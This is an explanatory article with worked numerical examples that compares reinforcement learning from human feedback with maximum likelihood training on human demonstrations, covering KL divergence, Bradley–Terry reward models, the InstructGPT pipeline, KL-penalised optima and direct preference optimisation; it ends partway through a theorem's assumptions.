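# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with maximum likelihood modelling of human choices

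## What are the two ways of learning from people's choices?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and maximum likelihood modelling are two ways of training a machine learning model on records of human choices. Maximum likelihood modelling fits a probability distribution to what people did, so that the model acts roughly as they did. RLHF fits a model of what people prefer, then trains another model to produce outputs that the first one scores highly. The two methods are easy to confuse because chatbot developers use both, usually one after the other on the same language model, and because RLHF itself includes a maximum likelihood step.

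### Demonstrations, comparisons and policies

Suppose 100 people answer the question "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" Sixty recommend covering the stain with salt, and forty recommend cold water and detergent. Each answer is a demonstration, a record of what a person did or wrote in a situation. The same 100 people then read both answers side by side and say which is better, and seventy pick the detergent. Each verdict is a comparison. These numbers are made up, but people who use salt out of habit may well recognise better advice when they read it.

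A model that answers questions like this one is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole answer $y$, so the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, gives a probability to every possible answer to the prompt. One policy might recommend salt nine times in ten and detergent once, while another might split evenly. Training picks one policy, and the two methods use different rules to pick it.

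### Likelihood

The likelihood of a policy is the probability that it assigns to the data people actually produced. Write $q$ for the probability of the salt answer. If the 100 people wrote independently, the probabilities of their answers multiply, and the likelihood of sixty salt answers and forty detergent answers is $q^{60}(1-q)^{40}$. Even at its highest this comes to about $6 \times 10^{-30}$, and a real dataset with thousands of long answers gives numbers too small for a computer to store. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

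$$60 \ln q + 40 \ln (1-q)$$

A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the $q$ that maximises the sum also maximises the product. The sum is −98.4 for $q = 0.9$ and −67.3 for $q = 0.6$, the highest for any $q$. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model with the highest sum.

Averaging the raw probabilities instead of their logs would lead to a different policy. The average is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which rises until $q$ reaches 1, so the best policy would always recommend salt. Under the log rule, that policy scores minus infinity for each of the forty people who recommended detergent. Lambert likewise warns that, for reward models, maximising an expected probability is not the same as maximising an expected log-probability.

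Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the answer is also a sum, taken over its tokens. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, write pretraining in this form, as minimising the average negative log-probability of a large body of text. Pretraining alone produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues with the same loss on demonstrations, but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model is trained to write answers and not questions. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

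### KL divergence

Both methods also need a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two. Let $P$ be the people in the example, with 0.6 on salt and 0.4 on detergent, and let $Q$ be the policy that puts 0.9 on salt and 0.1 on detergent. Then

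$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.6 \ln \tfrac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

The first calculation, the forward KL divergence, averages over what people write. The second, the reverse KL divergence, averages over what the policy writes. They can differ by much more than this. For a policy that always recommends salt, the forward divergence is infinite because people sometimes give an answer that the policy never gives. The reverse divergence is only 0.51 because people often recommend salt too.

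Raising the likelihood of people's answers is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence from people to the policy. The two log-likelihoods above, −67.3 and −98.4, differ by 31.1, which is the forward KL divergence of 0.311 multiplied by 100 people.

### From a comparison to a reward

Comparisons don't come with a number attached. Seventy people preferred detergent, and something has to turn that into a score for each answer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

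$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Inverting the formula shows that the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference. A 70% preference gives a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, a 90% preference gives about 2.2, and an even split gives zero. Rewards of 0 and 0.85 predict the same choices as rewards of 100 and 100.85, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

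*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A 70% chance corresponds to about 147 Elo points. The model assumes that gaps in reward add up, as gaps in Elo ratings do. If a commercial stain remover beats detergent 70% of the time, and detergent beats salt 70% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.69 and the stain remover must beat salt 84% of the time. Real judges may not be this consistent, and they also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, the chance that a person chooses the option with the lower reward shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

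### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF combines these pieces in sequence. Lambert counts three steps, while *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four, counting the collection of comparisons separately. The best-known example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT later followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a base model.

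The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 on answers that a team of about 40 contractors wrote to about 13,000 training prompts.

Next came the comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is a cheap way to get many of them. The researchers then took an SFT model, removed the final layer that chooses the next token, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. This is the reward model. Its loss on each comparison is

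$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. That is the negative log-probability of the contractor's verdict under the Bradley–Terry model, so fitting a reward model is maximum likelihood again, with verdicts in place of answers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the same fact in terms of divergence: minimising this loss minimises the KL divergence from the human labels to the model's predictions. In the tablecloth case the best fit is the one that predicts a 70% win for detergent.

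InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices about as often as the contractors agreed with one another, which was about 73% of the time. To test the models, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained on data from four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, and 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on.

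The last step is the reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The 31,000 prompts for this step carried no human labels at all. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

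Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which in this case is the SFT model, and the second term penalizes departures from it. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. If the new policy makes an answer twice as probable as the SFT model did, the penalty for that answer is $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$.

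Both averages in this formula are over answers that the policy generates (on-policy data), not answers written by people. People influence the policy through the reward model, which summarises their judgements, and through the reference model, which imitates their answers.

### Origins

The statistical models are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices among any number of options, in which the odds between two items stay the same regardless of the other options. With only two options, Luce's rule gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Behaviour cloning dates back at least to 1988, with ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Christiano and colleagues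 combined a learned model of comparisons with deep reinforcement learning in 2017, for video games and simulated robots. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. As of late 2026, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a base model into a finished assistant. RLHF comes between SFT and a newer form of reinforcement learning whose reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct.

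### What to fit, and what to do with the fit

The data can record what people do or what they choose. With either kind, one can keep the fitted model as an account of that behaviour or train a policy to score well according to the model, which gives four combinations.

| | Keep the fit as a prediction of people | Optimise a policy against the fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | SFT, or behaviour cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward |
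| **Comparisons** | Reward model as a predictor of choices | RLHF |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's demonstrations. For example, a driver who always slows down near schools presumably cares about something other than speed. One can then train a policy on the inferred reward, and that policy need not copy the driver's habits. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward, using people's preferences as evidence instead of their behaviour.

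Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is harder to place in the grid. It trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF. Its objective puts it in the bottom right cell, although it is trained by fitting a likelihood, as in the bottom left cell.

Researchers usually move from demonstrations to comparisons because people can recognise things they can't do. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to perform a backflip, but its body was so unlike a human's that nobody could easily demonstrate one, and there was no obvious formula for a good one. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach the robot. For most of the standard tasks they tested with the true reward hidden, between fifteen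 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, for text, judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

The two approaches differ in whether they fit the policy directly to people's answers, or fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers and then train the policy to increase the reward model's score. Both use maximum likelihood, which the standard pipeline applies in SFT and again in fitting the reward model. The main InstructGPT models use it a third time, during reinforcement learning, because Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards high log-probability on pretraining text, to stop the models from getting worse on standard language benchmarks.

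InstructGPT gives an early indication of how much this matters. The same contractors supplied the demonstrations and the comparisons, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. This isn't a clean test of the two objectives, because InstructGPT also learned from the comparisons, and RLHF trains directly for preference. A smaller finding from the same work is harder to dismiss. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by their loss on held-out demonstrations. Maximum likelihood alone would have favoured stopping there, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen passes because further training kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers.

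## What does each objective ask a model to do?

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Of the people who see the prompt, 70% write answer A and 30% write answer B. When people read both answers side by side, 70% say A is better. Because these figures match, any difference between the trained policies comes from the objectives. In practice the two kinds of data often differ, as they did in the tablecloth example.

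### Likelihood

Write $p(y)$ for the fraction of people who give answer $y$ to the prompt. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood chooses the policy with the highest average log-probability:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

A policy identical to the human distribution scores $L(p)$. Any other policy falls short of that by

$$L(p) - L(\pi) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

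which is the forward KL divergence. To show that nothing beats $p$, it's enough to show that this divergence is never negative, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Put $t = \pi(y)/p(y)$ and sum over the answers that people give:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y \pi(y) - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

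Both inequalities become equalities only if $\pi(y) = p(y)$ for every answer. The human distribution is therefore the one and only optimum.

In the example, a policy that gives A 70% of the time scores −0.611, compared with −0.693 for one that gives A 50% of the time and −0.765 for one that gives A 90% of the time. The likelihood objective has no setting that would make the policy favour A more strongly. If B is a common mistake, the highest-scoring policy makes that mistake 30% of the time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) calls this objective misaligned because it trains a model to imitate internet text, including plenty that people would rather it didn't imitate.

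### Reward without a penalty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference means a reward gap of about 0.847, so let B have a reward of 0 and A a reward of 0.847. A policy that gives A with probability $q$ then earns an expected reward of

$$q \times 0.847 + (1-q) \times 0 = 0.847\,q$$

This is a straight line in $q$ with its highest point at $q = 1$, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. The same is true for any number of answers, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

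The size of the gap has no effect on this. If only 51% of people preferred A, the gap would shrink to 0.04, and the best policy would still give A every time. If two answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them earns the same amount, so the objective does not favour keeping both. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the extreme case, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A policy that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that produces every correct answer.

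Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They point out that neither a perfect reward model nor a perfect search over answers would prevent it. They concede that one might want only the single best output for translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

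### Reward with a penalty

With the KL penalty included, the RLHF objective for one prompt can be written as a single average:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The bracket is the penalised reward of an answer. It falls as the policy gives that answer more often, whereas the plain reward does not depend on the policy. This is why the optimum can be a mixture of answers.

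To find the optimum, move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. The objective changes in proportion to the difference between their penalised rewards. At the maximum no such move can help, so every answer must have the same penalised reward. Call it $c$:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = c$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\, e^{-c/\beta}$$

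The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the last factor:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

This is the reward-tilted distribution. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model gives A and B equally often, then $e^{0.847/0.5} = (7/3)^2 \approx 5.44$, so A has a weight of $0.5 \times 5.44 = 2.72$ and B has a weight of 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 3.22, gives A a probability of 84%. At these probabilities, both answers have a penalised reward of 0.585. A has the higher plain reward, but the objective penalises the policy for giving A more often than the reference model does.

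The formula also shows that RLHF can't make an answer possible if it has zero probability under the reference model, however high its reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer that the reference model might give. For some answers, that probability may be too small to matter.

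Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant has no effect here, because adding 100 to both rewards, for example, multiplies every weight and their sum by the same factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by the sum.

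### RLHF as matching a target

The same algebra gives a second way to write the objective. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Put this into $J$ and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right] + \beta \ln Z = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$$

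The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to the reward-tilted distribution. The unique maximiser is $\pi^*$, by Gibbs' inequality.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that gives A half the time, the policy that gives A 84% of the time scores 0.585. Giving A 70% of the time scores 0.552, and always giving A scores 0.501. Always giving A therefore scores 0.084 less than the 84% policy, which is $\beta$ times its divergence of 0.169 from that policy.

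The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, while the rewritten objective measures its divergence from the tilted distribution.

Both methods minimise a KL divergence between the policy and a target distribution. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence from the human distribution, while RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence to a distribution built from a reference model, a reward and $\beta$. Each divergence is zero only when the policy equals its target. If the policy can represent any distribution, the direction of the divergence therefore doesn't affect the optimum, and the two methods' optimal policies differ only because their targets differ.

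Those targets could coincide. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that RLHF can reproduce a chosen distribution $p$ exactly with the right reward. That reward has to be $\beta \ln \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is positive for answers the reference gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. If the reference gives A 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.30 brings A to 70%. A reward model fitted to the comparisons has a gap of 0.85 instead, because it measures how strongly people prefer A without accounting for how often the reference already gives it.

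None of this holds without the penalty. In *Lecture 10* (2026), which accompanies the textbook, Lambert reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Those systems learn largely from rewards based on whether an answer is correct. They use the linear objective described earlier, which is maximised when the model gives only the highest-scoring answers. Lambert adds that training on the model's own samples still tends to keep it near its starting point, but this comes from the training process, not the objective.

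### How β and the reference change the result

With two answers, the tilted distribution is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this in the equivalent form $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$. The table gives the resulting probability of A. Under maximum likelihood, every cell would be 70%.

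| Reference model's probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |

RLHF matches maximum likelihood in only one cell, where the reference is even and $\beta = 1$. The third row is the realistic one, because the reference in the standard pipeline is an SFT model that has already learned to give A 70% of the time. In that row, RLHF raises A to 84% even at $\beta = 1$, because people's preference for A is counted twice, once in the demonstrations and once in the comparisons.

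Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower than 1. Slocum and colleagues put the typical range at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the odds of the preference to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. How far trained models narrow in this way is an empirical question.

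The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards and on the base model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two values of $\beta$ are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale. Dymetman calculates the effect of the base model when a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach 90% correct answers at the optimum, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the base model starts at 10% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. If the base model already gets 90% right, $\beta$ must be infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the success rate first and calculating $\beta$ from it.

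OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models also avoided a fixed $\beta$. According to Lambert's lecture, the researchers set a target KL divergence between the policy and the reference. A controller then raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target, and lowered it when the divergence was below. Developers who still use the penalty mostly prefer a small fixed $\beta$.

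### β and sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a trained language model's output more or less predictable. Sampling at temperature $t$ means raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. A low temperature favours whatever was already most probable.

When the reference policy gives every response equal probability, $\beta$ acts as a sampling temperature, because the tilted distribution is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of A from 70% to 84%, and so does sampling the $\beta = 1$ policy at a temperature of 0.5.

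When the reference is uneven, lowering $\beta$ and lowering the sampling temperature can have opposite effects. For example, if the reference gives A 10% of the time, the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ gives A 21% of the time. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ instead raises A's share to 38%, because the reward counts for more. Sampling the $\beta = 1$ policy at a temperature of 0.5 lowers A's share from 21% to 6%, because B was already the more probable answer. Lowering the temperature sharpens the whole distribution, including the part that comes from the reference, while lowering $\beta$ sharpens only the part that comes from the reward.

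A very high temperature makes all answers equally likely, but a very high $\beta$ returns the policy to the reference model. The contrast is clearest for answers with equal rewards, because RLHF leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at every value of $\beta$, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the reference model produces one of two equally good synonyms 90% of the time, so does the optimal policy, whereas a temperature of 0.5 would raise the 90% to almost 99%.

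Slocum and colleagues add a separate control that does act as a temperature. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. The other term is higher when the policy gives answers that are likely under the reference. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both terms by $\beta$. If the entropy instead has its own weight $\alpha$, the optimum is the RLHF optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled, so $\alpha/\beta$ is a temperature.

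That temperature applies to whole answers, whereas chatbots normally apply temperature one token at a time. Suppose 60% of answers about the tablecloth begin with "Sprinkle" and 40% with "Soak". Half of the "Sprinkle" answers recommend salt and half recommend baking soda, while all the "Soak" answers are identical. Soaking is then the most common answer, at 40%, against 30% for each of the others. A temperature of 0.5 on whole answers raises soaking to 47%. The same temperature applied token by token raises "Sprinkle" to 69% at the first word, so soaking drops to 31%, behind salt and baking soda at 35% each.

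### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, which describes what answers to expect before anyone has judged them, and the reward supplies the evidence.

To make this exact, they let $e^{r(y)}$ be the probability that answer $y$ is acceptable. This requires rewards of zero or less, which adding the same constant to every reward can ensure. In the example, setting $r(A) = \ln 0.7$ and $r(B) = \ln 0.3$ keeps the gap at 0.847. A judge then sees answers drawn from the reference and approves A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the reference gives A and B equally often, 70% of the approved answers are A. If the reference gives A 10% of the time, the judge approves A in 7% of draws and B in 27%, so A makes up 21% of the approved answers. The 70% and 21% are the figures in the $\beta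 = 1$ column.

A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to more judges. At $\beta = 0.5$ an answer needs the approval of two independent judges. A gets it with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.09, so A's share is 84%. At $\beta = 0.1$ an answer needs the approval of all ten judges.

Drawing and discarding answers like this is called rejection sampling, and it reaches the target without any training. RLHF trains a policy to approximate the same target. For $\beta = 1$, Korbak and colleagues derive its objective from an inequality that holds for every policy:

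$$\ln P(\text{acceptable}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The left side is the log-probability that a draw from the reference is acceptable, and the right side is the RLHF objective. The two are equal only when the policy is the posterior. Statisticians call this method variational inference. It raises a lower bound until the approximation is as close to the posterior as the model allows.

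On this reading, the penalty supplies the prior as well as keeping the policy near its starting point. We can also distinguish two ways RLHF can go wrong, since the target may be a poor description of what people want, or the trained policy may fail to reach a good target.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation isn't what makes RLHF work. Reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, and a related method, generative distributional control, gets comparable results by minimising a forward KL divergence instead of maximising a reward. This is good evidence that matching a distribution matters, but weaker evidence that reward is unimportant, since in RLHF the reward helps to define that distribution.

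The Bayesian reading is also least natural at the settings developers use. At $\beta = 0.1$, the posterior gives a single 70/30 split as much weight as if ten independent judges had each confirmed it, although nobody collected those extra judgements. Korbak and colleagues absorb $\beta$ into the reward and acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

### When the model is too simple for its target

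If the policy can't match its target exactly, the direction of the divergence starts to matter. Dymetman shows that the identity between penalised reward and reverse KL still holds within a limited family of models, so RLHF finds the member with the lowest reverse KL divergence to the tilted distribution. Maximum likelihood finds the member with the lowest forward KL divergence from the human data.

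Giving both methods the same target isolates the effect of direction. Suppose drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. Seventy per cent pass about 2 metres to the left of its centre and 30% pass about 2 metres to the right. Each group's positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The model can represent only one bell curve.

Minimising forward KL gives the curve the same mean and variance as the data. The curve is centred 0.8 metres left of the obstacle's centre and has a standard deviation of 1.86 metres. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve almost exactly on the left-hand group.

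| One-peaked model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, centred 0.8 m to the left | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Narrow curve on the left-hand group | 26 | 0.36 |

The narrow curve has a huge forward divergence because it assigns almost no probability to the 30% of drivers who pass on the right. The wide curve has a large reverse divergence because about 38% of its paths come within a metre of the obstacle's centre, where almost no human driver went. Ignoring 30% of drivers is a serious error if the aim is to predict traffic, but the narrow curve is much better for steering a car because it avoids the obstacle.

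The figure of 0.36 is $-\ln 0.7$. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule that if the peaks don't overlap and the model must copy one of them, its reverse KL divergence is minus the log of that peak's share. Copying the right-hand group would give $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$, so minimising reverse KL favours the largest group. The divergence from copying that group is 0.36 whether the other 30% of drivers form one group or ten.

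Dymetman found the same pattern in a language model small enough for exact calculation. Each text is a sequence of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model produces a matching sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third.

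When $\beta$ was 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. When $\beta$ was 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman also fitted the same kind of policy by minimising forward KL, with the base model's matching sequences as the target. That policy kept much more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences matched. Dymetman presents the first result as a failure. The first policy does fail to copy the target, but it is better than the second for someone who needs a single matching sequence.

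A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Dymetman let the policy condition on both earlier tokens, it could represent the target exactly, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small values of $\beta$. The derivations above identify the optimum but don't show whether training reaches it.

Results for one-peaked models also do not always hold for models with more peaks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that already covers an old peak, representing what it knows, and has to learn a new one. The forward KL version trained on samples from the new peak, and the reverse KL version trained on its own samples. They compared the two once each had raised its overlap with the new peak by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a one-peaked model, forward KL lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and reverse KL lost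 0.70, which fits the usual view that reverse KL abandons peaks. With a two-peaked model, forward KL lost more than reverse KL. It lost 0.12, while the reverse KL version moved its spare peak to the new one and left the old one largely intact.

The forward version was at a disadvantage because its training data contained nothing from the old peak. But fine-tuning data usually leaves out most of what a model has already learned, and Chen and colleagues argue that real language models have many peaks, so the two-peaked simulation is the closer comparison.

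## When do the two objectives give the same model, and why do they part in practice?

Maximum likelihood and RLHF have different targets, but a policy can reach the RLHF target by maximising the likelihood of people's judgements of answers, rather than of the answers people write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this, and proofs that RLHF and maximum likelihood coincide build on it. The two kinds of training still give different results in experiments, and researchers disagree about why.

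### From the RLHF optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is a nuisance, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \ln Z(x)$, so it cancels:

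$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward has disappeared. What remains is a formula for the probability of a verdict in terms of the policy, the reference model and $\beta$. One can now look for the policy that gives the recorded verdicts the highest probability, by minimising

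$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is again the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the ordinary reward model loss, with $\beta \ln (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the policy's implicit reward. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on comparisons.

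When 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, DPO fits their choices best with an implicit reward gap of 0.847. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the log-odds of A must be $0.847/0.5 = 1.69$, so the policy gives A 84% of the time. RLHF leads to the same policy, but DPO reaches this result without sampling any answers during training.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's size is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong verdict. At the start, when the policy equals the reference model, that probability is 50%. Once it has fallen to 10%, the comparison has a fifth of its original influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

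They also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons don't determine.

### The equivalence theorems

All of this assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Real networks are more limited, and in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked when RLHF and direct fitting still agree. They write $\Pi$ for the set of policies that a network can represent and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of rewards that a reward model can represent. Every policy also defines a reward, the log-probability it gives to a whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. They call this a local reward model. The usual kind is a global reward model, which reads the whole answer and outputs one number.

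Their main theorem has four assumptions:

- The global reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the local ones can.
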